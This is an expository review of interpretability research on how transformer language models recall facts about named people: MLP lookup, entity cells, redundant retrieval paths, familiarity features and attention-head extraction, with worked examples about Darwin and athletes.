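The layers divide less neatly than this. Linear probes trained on some athletes and tested on others improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The probes were already right about half the time on the summed name, before any of the five layers had processed it. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown combinations, even in layer 1, which wouldn't happen if that layer scrambled names regardless of what the model knew.

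There is better evidence that the layers separate similar names. The team compared the average MLP output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with the average for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. They scaled the distance between the averages so that 0 meant the output was the sum of separate contributions from the first name and surname, and 1 meant the swapped names were no closer to the real ones than arbitrary names were. Most MLP layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7. They scored between 0.2 and 0.4 when the weights were randomly shuffled, so training seems to have strengthened the separation. This is consistent with a partial version of the hypothesis, in which early layers separate names and begin to retrieve facts at the same time.

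Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, one neuron in layer 5 was more active for the baseball player 89 per cent of the time. Replacing its output with its average raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 0.85 to 0.75. In other text, the neuron also responded to cricket and to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links". Hundreds of the athletes play baseball, so the neuron is not an entity cell, which would respond to only one person.

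### Why memorised facts may have no intermediate steps

The project took six to seven months of full-time work, and the team thought it had mostly failed to explain the lookup. Google DeepMind's fourth article on the project argues that there may have been little to find.

The argument starts from the difference between memorising and generalising. A network that recognises objects in images can use edges, which also help it recognise images it has never seen. A researcher may therefore find a neuron that detects edges and understand why it is useful. No such feature helps with pure memorisation. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team, so the network has to store each answer separately.

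A neuron in the middle of such a lookup might have an activation of 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other values for other athletes. The full list would describe the neuron exactly for those athletes, but there may be no simpler description. The neurons' lists only have to add up to the right answers. The network may also preserve features such as "the first name is George", but these don't explain how it finds the sport. The only meaningful intermediate results should be rough versions of the answer, such as the activity of the baseball neuron.

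This conclusion follows almost by definition, because Nanda and colleagues call a task pure memorisation only if no shared feature helps to solve it. Much recall about people doesn't fit that definition, since names give clues to nationality, and knowing that someone was a Victorian naturalist makes some birthplaces and opinions far more likely than others. The team accepts that such rules of thumb could produce recognisable intermediate results. They also examined only 1,500 facts, in layers with about 50,000 neurons, so they may have missed a simpler description, and they say they are nowhere near being able to rule this out.

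Recall and active modelling should still differ in a way researchers can test. The rule that predicts where Darwin will look for his beetle also applies to many other stories, so a model that works out the answer should have intermediate results, such as where Darwin last saw the beetle. If researchers find a vector that represents this location, and changing it changes the answer as expected, the model is doing more than looking up a fact about Darwin. Failing to find one is only weak evidence of recall, because they may have looked in the wrong place.

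### The name matters, the earlier text hardly does

The lookup depends on the name and hardly at all on the text before it, which is the most useful result for separating recall from modelling. The example about Tiger Woods might have prompted Pythia to look for a sport when it reached the next name, so the team gave the model only a start-of-text marker followed by a name such as "George Brett". The classifier could still read the sport from the early layers with little loss of accuracy. The model apparently looks up an athlete's sport whenever it reads the name, even if nothing has suggested that sport is relevant.

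Google DeepMind also tested whether early layers generally ignore distant text. The researchers ran Pythia on passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and saved the vectors at sampled tokens. They then cut all but the last few tokens before each sampled token, ran the model again and compared the new vectors with the saved ones. To compare them, they subtracted the average vector across all tokens and computed cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

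In the earliest layers, similarity was typically above 0.9, though often below 0.95. A similarity of 0.9 means the two vectors share about 81 per cent of their content, since $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Similarity fell gradually up to about layer 10 of the model's 32, then levelled off. Removing the nearby tokens as well made the vectors much less similar, even after layer 0. The early layers therefore respond to context, but mainly to the last few words. Even with ten preceding tokens kept, similarity was usually below 1.

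The main exceptions were punctuation marks and common words such as "and" or "of". Their vectors depended much more on distant text, possibly because models store summaries of earlier text at these positions. Other tokens made of letters, which would include most pieces of names, depended very little on distant text.

Names shared by several people are a harder case, because the name alone does not identify the person. "Michael Jordan", for example, could mean the basketball player or a well-known computer scientist. Nanda and colleagues guess, but did not test, that the model either ignores the less famous man or retrieves a mixture of facts that later layers sort out using the context.

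In the story about Darwin's beetle, the early layers should therefore add "naturalist" and perhaps "natural selection" at his name, although neither is needed to follow the story. At the final mention of his name, these additions should be nearly the same whether or not he saw the beetle being moved, but a record of where he thinks the beetle is must differ between the two versions. A difference alone would not prove that the model tracks his belief, because by the middle layers the vector at his name can also contain other information from the story.

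### Evidence from newer models

Later studies support the general picture but disagree about which components add the facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the earlier tests on 17 models with up to 14 billion weights. Early MLP layers had the largest effect in LLaMA 3.1 8B and most of the GPT models. In the Qwen 2.5 models, restoring the output of early attention layers at the last token of the subject also brought back much of the correct answer's probability. Zeroing those layers at that token sharply reduced the share of related words. They measured this share with a version of the attributes rate that also accepts words of similar meaning. They conclude that Qwen models recall facts more through early attention than through MLP layers.

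Choe and colleagues' severing test gave a different result. In the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, keeping the most influential attention layer in its corrupted state reduced the restored effect by only 8 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the MLP layer. They attribute this to information travelling around the blocked attention layer, and trust the zeroing test more.

The zeroing results don't settle where Qwen stores the facts, because zeroing early attention also stops the model from combining the parts of the name. In the athlete study, removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 ruined the lookup, even though the MLP layers performed it. A Qwen model that can't connect "Michael" to "Jordan" couldn't retrieve the facts about him, wherever it stores them. The pattern also varies within model families, as the 3-billion-weight LLaMA 3.2 depended mainly on early attention in the zeroing test.

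*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) examines the same kind of recall in more detail. It replaces the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a substitute whose components are easier to interpret. When the model had to name Michael Jordan's sport, some early components responded to particular tokens, while later ones represented more abstract concepts. Activity related to basketball also suppressed football as an answer. The match with the athlete study is encouraging but not conclusive, because the substitute only approximates the original layers.

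Newer evidence also suggests that early processing depends little on distant text. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe on isolated words to predict whether a model would rebuild a split word. In all twelve of their models, the probe worked almost as well on words inside ordinary sentences at the depth where most rebuilding was complete. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports a related result for whole entities. When the researchers stopped the surrounding words from attending to an entity's name, the model could still recover the concept of the entity by attending to the name alone, but it often could not reproduce the exact name.

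To distinguish recall from modelling, it is more important to know whether the facts appear when the model processes the name alone than whether attention or MLP layers supply them. Researchers can check this in any model whose internal vectors they can read, by giving it only the name and probing those vectors for attributes.

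## Whether knowledge of one person sits in few neurons or many layers

A model retrieves facts about a person when it processes their name, but two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how much of the network this involves. One found that changing a single neuron in an early layer made Qwen2.5-7B lose most of what it could recall about Barack Obama. The other found that several layers usually had to process a name before the model could give a fact about that person, and that most facts could reach the answer by more than one route. Both findings could be right if one neuron helps to identify Obama while many others supply the facts about him.

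### One neuron for Barack Obama

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* uses the term *entity cell* for a single MLP neuron that responds consistently to one named entity and affects recall about it. The term alludes to "grandmother cells", hypothetical brain cells that each respond to one familiar person. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025), the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga found human neurons that fired for both a picture of Oprah Winfrey and her written name. Quiroga did not conclude that the brain has only one such neuron per person, because an electrode would have almost no chance of finding it. In a language model, researchers can check every neuron, including the roughly 530,000 in the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-7B.

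To find candidates, the researchers gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and recorded each neuron's activation $a$ at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they rescaled the activations using each neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over 399 generic prompts:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

They then calculated a stability score for each neuron over the prompts about one entity:

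$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron whose $z$ averages 10 scores 100 if the standard deviation is 1, but only 20 if it is 5. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate. For 99 per cent of the 200 well-known entities in the study, that neuron was in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28.

The score doesn't measure whether a neuron also responds to other names, so it could select one that responds to names in general. This seems to have been rare, because nearly every entity got a different neuron. But Helen of Troy shares a neuron with Troy, Atlético de Madrid with Madrid, and the Empire of Japan with Japan. Each pair of names ends in the same word, so these neurons may respond to that word rather than to an entity. Other neurons depend less on the exact wording, since most misspellings and rewordings of Obama's name led to the same neuron,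 as did the name of Paris in several scripts.

To test whether the Obama neuron, in layer 2, matters for recall, the researchers multiplied its activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They scored recall by the log-probability of the correct answers, with the model's performance on unfamiliar names as the baseline. At −3, recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump barely changed, at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 candidate neurons, this kind of suppression substantially reduced recall about the matching entity without making the model's output collapse.

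A second experiment activated the neuron where the name was missing. The researchers took 262 questions about the 131 entities and kept the 109 that the model could answer with the name present. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable. They replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector there to an average over many entities. Finally, they set the neuron's activation to

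$$m + \alpha(v - m)$$

where $m$ is its value for the average entity, $v$ its value for the entity in question, and $\alpha$ the strength of the intervention. Activating the right neuron produced a correct answer in 63.3 per cent of cases. The average vector alone managed 1.8 per cent, and so did activating another entity's neuron. Using several neurons instead of one hardly helped, raising the number of entities that passed from 41 to 42 out of 79.

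### How much the single neuron explains

Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 is harsher than removing the neuron. Setting the activation to zero only removes the neuron's contribution, whereas a factor of −3 replaces that contribution with its opposite at triple strength. This may push the vector away from anything the model associates with Obama. Recall could then fail even if the other neurons would have been enough to identify him.

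The injections were also strong. For each entity, the researchers tried nine strengths between 1 and 200 and reported the best one, which they acknowledge may make the results optimistic. A strength of 1 gives the neuron its normal value for Obama, and a strength of 200 moves it 200 times as far from the average as that value. The starting vector also helped because it already represented a typical entity, so the neuron only needed to determine which one.

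The search was noisy. The researchers list 100 templates but used only two prompts per entity to locate its neuron. Two activations can be almost equal by chance, which makes the denominator of $S$ tiny and the score huge. Among half a million neurons, such chance matches could explain some of the 69 candidates that failed the suppression test.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* also provides limited evidence about people, since its headline numbers cover 200 entities that are mostly places, films and other things. Only 48 count as people, and 26 of those passed the suppression test. The 26 include the gods Thor and Krishna and the bare names "Peter" and "Paul". The candidate neurons for George Washington, Mark Twain and the naturalist Carl Linnaeus failed. Since the researchers chose popular entities, the results don't show whether a model has such neurons for obscure people.

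Ordinary instruction tuning made little difference. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Models from other families gave much weaker results, even when the researchers injected up to five neurons at a time:

| Model | Neurons that passed suppression (of 200) | Of these, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
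| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, suppressing the Obama neuron also reduced recall about the control entity. The top neurons in these other model families tended to be in deeper layers and more widely spread than in Qwen2.5-7B.

A model can represent a person's identity compactly without confining it to one neuron. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examined five models and found that information about entities occupies a low-dimensional linear subspace in early layers. Such a subspace is spanned by a few directions in the residual stream, and many neurons can contribute to each direction. Llama and Mistral might therefore identify Obama compactly even if no single neuron controls access to the facts about him.

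### Several layers for one fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced individual facts rather than people. They asked which layers must process the name before a model can complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". A minimal attribute-computation path is their term for a set of layers that is enough for this, but would not be if any layer were removed.

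1. *Lock* finds where the path ends. The experimenter copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all higher layers, so that the name receives no further processing. The path ends at the earliest layer where the model still answers "German".
2. *Isolate* finds which of the layers before that point the model needs. The experimenter also runs the prompt with "Bill Gates", for whom the answer is "English". Merkel's initial token vectors go straight to the first layer on the path, and each later layer on the path receives the output of the one before it. The layers in between receive the vectors from the Gates run. If the model still answers "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel's name.

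The search repeatedly jumps as far ahead as it can without losing the answer. In Hochman and colleagues' illustration, lock places the end of the path at layer 9. A jump from the initial vectors to layer 5 fails because the model then answers "English", but a jump to layer 4 works, and so does the next one, from layer 4 to layer 8.

They applied the method to 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B with 32 layers and Qwen3 8B with 36:

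| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average path length | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Qwen's last layer and path length are both given as 7.97, probably by coincidence rather than misprint. Layer numbering starts at 0, and the path length also counts the initial token vectors as a step. A path that ends at layer 4 and skips nothing has length 6, because it includes layers 0 to 4 and the initial vectors. The length is therefore the number of the last layer, plus 2, minus the number of skipped layers. For Qwen, this gives 7.97 + 2 − 2.0 = 7.97. For LLaMA, it gives 4.61 + 2 − 0.7 = 5.91, which matches the reported length. When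 Hochman and colleagues repeated the search with a different way of filling the skipped layers, the two Qwen figures differed slightly, at 8.02 and 7.92.

To look for alternative paths, Hochman and colleagues dropped the requirement that the path end by the layer found by lock. For about a third of the facts, they could also build a working path by joining the start of the original path to the end of the alternative one. A model evidently has several ways to get from a name to a fact. It is less clear whether it uses the deeper alternatives in an ordinary run, because the experimenters had blocked the usual route. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When Hochman and colleagues stopped filling the skipped layers with information about the wrong person, the average end point in LLaMA moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73.

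Even the vector at the end of a path often isn't enough on its own. In one test, the higher layers received that vector, but all earlier processing of the name came from the run with the wrong person. LLaMA then failed to give the right answer for 44.5 per cent of facts, and Qwen for 56.05 per cent. In these cases, later positions in the prompt must also have used information from earlier stages of that processing.

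The wording of the prompts makes it harder to compare these paths with how a model looks up a person when it reads a name alone. In most of the prompts, the relation comes before the name, so the vector at "Merkel" can already contain information about "mother tongue". Some layers on a path may therefore process the question as well as the person. Hochman and colleagues found no strong overall effect of word order, but they had few prompts in which the name came first.

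Finally, the researchers looked for a step at which the model identified the person. They inserted vectors taken from points along the path into a prompt that lists names with short descriptions, and checked whether the model wrote out the full name. It did so for only 12.9 per cent of LLaMA's paths and 9.1 per cent of Qwen's. A model can apparently retrieve a fact without first forming a representation from which the name can be read. It may still have identified the person, because a model can recover the concept of an entity without being able to reproduce the exact name.

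### Whether the two findings conflict

When the researchers activated Obama's neuron at "X", the later layers still turned its output into an answer about his wife, so the neuron could give access to that fact rather than store it. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* interprets these neurons in roughly this way, with the facts themselves stored in a distributed form. Similarly, Hochman and colleagues explain that edits at unexpected layers can succeed by changing a step that the answer depends on, even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

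Redundancy is harder to reconcile with entity cells. If most facts have an alternative path, the model should often still recall them after losing one neuron, yet suppressing Obama's neuron nearly eliminated recall about him. Scaling the neuron by a factor of −3 may add a misleading signal that disrupts every path, or all the paths may share an early step that identifies him. Researchers could test this in Qwen2.5-7B by setting the neuron to zero and searching for paths that avoid its layer. If the model still answered correctly along such a path, the neuron would not be the only way to reach facts about him.

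The best evidence for entity cells comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which Hochman and colleagues did not examine. Both studies examined versions of Llama 3.1 8B, where paths through several layers were the norm and only five neurons passed both tests for entity cells. The evidence for entity cells was also weaker in Qwen3 8B, the only other model the studies have in common, than in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B could plausibly reach distributed facts through a compact access point, but other models may not work this way.

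The athlete study, in which different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan, fits the idea that facts are distributed. It is also evidence against a powerful Jordan neuron in the part of Pythia 2.8B that the team tested, because disabling such a neuron would have harmed all nine facts. However, the team tested only layers 2 to 6, and many of Qwen's entity cells are in layers 0 and 1. The team also replaced each neuron's output with its average, a much weaker intervention than reversing it. Other components might also compensate for the loss of a single neuron, as Google DeepMind notes.

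A reliable entity cell for Charles Darwin would help separate recalling facts about him from modelling his mind. Suppressing the cell should make the model worse at naming his birthplace and his theory, since both facts depend on knowing who he is, but should have little effect on where the model predicts he will look for his beetle. Darwin was not among the 200 entities, so an experimenter would first have to check whether the model has such a neuron for him.

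### Recognising a name without recalling a fact

A model can also register that a name is familiar without retrieving anything about the person. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found components that respond to familiarity in Google's Gemma 2 models. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the model for several attributes of each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

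They then used sparse autoencoders to find features in the vector at the last token of each name. For every feature they calculated a separation score:

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_{\text{known}}$ and $f_{\text{unknown}}$ are the shares of known and unknown names for which the feature is active. A feature active for 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. The best features worked for all four types of entity and were in the middle layers. One was active for LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented title *20 Angry Men*.

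A feature that responds in the same way to LeBron James and a film does not contain the facts about either. Finding a known-entity feature active at Darwin's name shows that the model recognises the name, but it does not locate any fact about him, let alone a model of his mind.

Recognition seems to affect whether a model tries to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity feature's direction to the residual stream of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction instead made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would normally have declined to answer questions about.

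The features may work partly by controlling attention. The heads that carry attributes from the name to the answer attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known names. Google DeepMind noticed a similar effect in Pythia, where MLP layer 1 seemed to affect whether later heads attended to a name as an athlete's, but not which sport they extracted from it.

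These interventions were very strong, adding about twice the length of the residual stream vector itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore tested the same features at values that occur in ordinary prompts. They paired a question about an unknown entity with a similar one about a known entity, then copied the feature's value from the first into the second. They measured the result as a fraction of the natural difference:

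$$\rho = \frac{\text{rate of declining after copying} - \text{rate before}}{\text{natural difference in rates}}$$

Suppose a model declines 60 per cent of questions about unknown entities and 10 per cent of those about known ones. If copying the feature's value raises the rate for known entities to 15 per cent, $\rho$ is 5 divided by 50, or 0.1. A value of 1 would mean the feature accounts for the whole difference.

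Che and Li confirmed that strong steering makes Gemma 2 2B decline to answer, but copying the natural values of either feature transferred only a small part of the difference. They also tested a direction computed from the average vectors for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing it had the stronger effect. Familiarity is clearly represented in these models, but the two published features are probably a small part of what normally decides whether Gemma answers. The experiments on entity cells also pushed neurons far beyond their usual values, so they need the same check.

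A language model can distinguish real names from invented ones and still answer questions when it doesn't know the facts. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models from four families with questions about 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. Linear probes distinguished real from invented names in every family, but only Gemma-4-12B declined to answer. Qwen3-14B's vectors distinguished the two kinds of name, yet the model answered confidently even though only 16 per cent of its answers about the most popular tenth of the real entities were correct.

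Familiarity is also a matter of degree in some models. In Bielik-11B, a model trained largely for Polish, the correlation between the probe's score and Wikipedia page views was 0.57. The share of correct answers rose from 6 per cent for the least popular tenth to 68 per cent for the most popular. In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, the correlation was only about 0.1. A probe that reliably separates Darwin from an invented naturalist may therefore be a poor measure of how many facts the model has stored about Darwin.

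### How false recognition leads to invented facts

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced what happens when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, is given an unknown name. The paper used the substitute layers of *Circuit Tracing* to work out how the model's features influence one another, then tested the results by intervening in the original model. Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport he plays, it produced an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

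Lindsey and colleagues found that a group of "can't answer" features was active by default when a user asked a question. Features for unfamiliar names made this group more active. Michael Jordan's name activated known-entity features, which suppressed the group and let the model answer "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for the unfamiliar name Batkin, Haiku answered with an apparently random sport, in one case chess.

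This arrangement can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It replied that it could not confidently name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and an author of the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-entity features even though Haiku could not recall a paper by him, and it then presumably produced a plausible one from his field. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer about Karpathy too.

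A model could invent a biography in the same way, one sentence at a time. The name stays familiar throughout, whether or not the model has stored the fact needed for the next sentence. It could then follow a few true facts about someone's profession and nationality with a plausible but false account of their education, prizes and death.

The features explain only part of this behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues had to use interventions that were large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

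The Karpathy error shows why experimenters need to check the content of an answer as well as whether it depends on the name. Replacing "Karpathy" with a historian's name would almost certainly change the title Haiku gives, so the answer depends on something Haiku has stored about Karpathy, probably his field, since he did not write the paper. The same could happen with opinions. If a model attributes a view to Darwin that he never expressed, it may have retrieved only "Victorian naturalist" from his name and filled in a typical opinion, without working out what Darwin himself would have thought.

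## How attention heads pick out the fact a prompt asks for

After enrichment, the vector at "Darwin" contains many attributes, such as his birthplace, profession and theory. To complete the prompt "Charles Darwin's birthplace was", the model needs only the birthplace, and it has to produce it at the last token of the prompt. Only attention moves information between positions, so researchers have looked for the selection step in the attention heads. They broadly agree that information about the person and about the question reaches the last position in separate steps, but they don't agree on how the two combine. The question may direct a head to the right attribute, or many components may each add weak evidence that favours the right answer only when added together.

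### Cutting the last token off from the name

In their 2023 study of recall, Geva and colleagues used attention knockout, which blocks the flow of information from one position to another. A head normally computes its attention weights as

$$a_{r,c} = \frac{\exp(q_r\cdot k_c/\sqrt{d_h} + M_{rc})}{\sum_{j\le r}\exp(q_r\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h} + M_{rj})}$$

where $q_r$ is the query vector at the current position, $k_c$ is the key vector at an earlier one, and $d_h$ is their length. The term $M_{rc}$ is normally zero. Setting it to minus infinity makes the weight $a_{r,c}$ exactly zero, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to one. Causal tracing finds the states that carry a fact, whereas knockout finds the layers at which information moves.

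Geva and colleagues blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in only one layer could pass through the next. Cutting the last position off from the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the model's answer by up to 60 per cent, for example from 0.50 to 0.20. Cutting it off from the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation first and information about the person later. This order held whether the name came before or after the rest of the prompt.

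These effects are this large partly because GPT models depend heavily on the first token of any text, whatever it is. When the researchers left that token unblocked, the largest effect of blocking the name fell from 60 to 40 per cent, but both peaks remained.

Newer models also seem to get the relation mainly from outside the name. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to identify which of five relations a text expressed, using what each attention head adds just before the answer. In Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights, the probes were right about 90 per cent of the time. Probes given only what the heads brought from the subject's last token were right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

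### Extraction events

Geva and colleagues looked for where the answer appears by reading each attention layer's output at the last position through the logit lens. They counted an extraction event when the highest-scoring token matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer produced such an event for 68.2 per cent of prompts, and at least one MLP layer did for 31.3 per cent. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7 and 41 per cent.

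Extraction by attention in GPT-2 XL depended on both the name and the rest of the prompt. Blocking attention to the name reduced the extraction rate from 68.2 to 30.2 per cent, and blocking attention to the other tokens reduced it to 31.5 per cent. When the last position could attend only to itself and the last token of the name, the rate was 44.4 per cent.

The attention layers do more than copy the top token from the name's vector. At extraction events, the answer is the top token in the attention output, but its average rank in the name's vector was 999.5 out of about 50,000 tokens. A few very poor ranks could inflate this average, so the answer may usually rank closer to the top.

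Some heads also seem to hold facts in their own weights. If $E$ is the matrix of token vectors, with one column per token, the product

$$G = E^{\top} W_{OV} E$$

gives the score that a head would add to each output token when it attends to each input token. For 30.2 per cent of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, some head had the answer among its ten highest scores for one of the name's tokens. These links were spread over 150 heads. Geva and colleagues conclude that attention weights store factual associations too, although the calculation uses raw token vectors instead of the enriched ones that the heads actually receive.

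Many of the examples look more like guesses from names than facts about people. One head links "Sven" to "Swedish" and "oglu" to "Turkish". Another links "van" to "Amsterdam", which gives the right answer for the theologian Philippus van Limborch but would give the same answer for many other Dutch people.

### Adding up partial evidence

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined individual heads in Pythia 2.8B, the model from the athlete study, using 106 prompts about ten relations. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so they could calculate how much each position raised the score of each possible answer. They compared the right answer with other facts about the subject and with other answers of the right type. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", the first group included "Lakers" and the second included "tennis".

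They found four groups of components that raise the right answer's score:

- *Subject heads* get more than ten times as much of their effect on the right answer from the name as from the rest of the prompt. They add facts about the person.
- *Relation heads* show the opposite pattern. They raise many answers of the right type, such as a range of sports, without favouring the correct one.
- *Mixed heads* draw on both the name and the relation.
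- *MLP layers* at the last position also raise many answers of the right type.

On average, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the right answer's score, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLP layers 30 per cent. These shares exclude several components that lower the score.

The following invented scores for "Charles Darwin's birthplace was" show how the groups could produce an answer that none of them ranks first:

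| | Shrewsbury | London | England | evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed heads | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

The subject heads favour "evolution", the mixed heads favour "England", and the other two groups favour "London". "Shrewsbury" has the highest total because every group adds to its score. If these were the only four candidates, softmax would give "Shrewsbury" a probability of 66 per cent and "London" 24 per cent. Without the subject heads, "London" would lead by 8 to 7. Without the relation heads, "Shrewsbury" would still have the highest total, so an experimenter who removed them and checked only the answer would wrongly conclude that they did nothing.

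In the real model, how much each group mattered depended on the relation. Chughtai and colleagues removed each group's direct contribution to the output and measured the rise in prediction error. For sports, removing the subject heads lowered the typical probability of the right answer only from about 0.51 to 0.45, whereas removing the MLP layers lowered it to about 0.02. For the country a person comes from, removing the subject heads lowered that probability from about 0.31 to 0.03.

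Subject heads also extract facts that the prompt doesn't ask for, which Chughtai and colleagues call misfiring. After "Alan Turing is a professor at the university of", the model ranked "Manchester" first, but it also ranked "computer science" 14th and "Bletchley Park" 30th. The researchers tested only short prompts that ask for facts. If the heads also misfire in stories, "natural selection" could become active at the last token of the story about Darwin's beetle, even though the story doesn't require it.

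The additive account also suggests how a model can answer a question that has no true answer. One of the study's prompts is "Charles Darwin is a professor at the university of", though Darwin never held a professorship. Relation heads would make universities in general more likely, and subject heads might do the same for places connected with him, such as Cambridge, where he studied. Together, these effects could produce a confident but false answer.

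This account partly conflicts with Geva and colleagues' view, which is that the last position uses the relation as a query to extract the right attribute. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the name clearly depended on the question, all involving countries. One attended more to the name when the prompt asked for a country or city. The studies may differ because they measured different things. Geva and colleagues read the output of whole attention layers, and a layer could rank the answer first by adding the outputs of a subject head and a relation head.

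Larger models may also combine the information earlier. In Pythia 6.9B, one head raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the words naming the relation, such as "sport". When Chughtai and colleagues stopped those words from attending to the name, the head raised the scores of the same sports for every player. Earlier layers had evidently copied the player's sport to the word "sport". An attention pattern therefore shows which words a head reads from, but not where the information at those words originated.

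### Replacing the whole route with one matrix

If selection is mostly a matter of addition, a simple formula might reproduce it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to replace everything between the enriched name and the answer with one matrix and one constant vector for each relation $r$:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

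Here $s$ is the vector in a middle layer at the last token of the name. The result approximates the final vector, which the model decodes into the first token of its answer. LRE stands for linear relational embedding.

The matrix comes from the model itself, without any training. Let $F(s)$ be the final vector that the model computes from $s$ when the prompt asks for a given relation. Near a known example $s_i$, a first-order approximation is

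$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i(s - s_i)$$

where $J_i$ contains the derivatives of $F$ at $s_i$. The researchers set $W_r$ to the average of $J_i$ over eight examples, and $b_r$ to the average of $F(s_i) - J_i s_i$. The average matrix underestimates how strongly the output changes from one subject to another, so they multiplied it by a factor $\beta$, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

They tested the formula on 47 relations and measured how often it gave the same answer as the model, which they call faithfulness. Faithfulness exceeded 60 per cent for almost half of the relations. They also ran the formula backwards to calculate how to change a subject's vector so that the model would give a different answer. When they changed the vector for Miles Davis in this way, GPT-J wrote that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The formula therefore captures something the model uses for these relations.

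For other relations, the formula fails badly. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but the formula matched its answers less than 6 per cent of the time. In the worst failures, the answer was the name of a person or company. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for a single layer to encode them all linearly.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same split in OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness was 87.5 per cent for the capitals of countries, but 7.5 per cent for people's fathers. To explain this, they built a similar readout from the prompt "is known for", which mentions no relation, and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to each question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. A relation therefore seems easier to decode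 when its answer is prominent among the model's associations with the name. OLMo's free-form text about athletes mentioned their sport 69 per cent of the time, while its text about people whose fathers were in the dataset mentioned the father only 11 per cent of the time.

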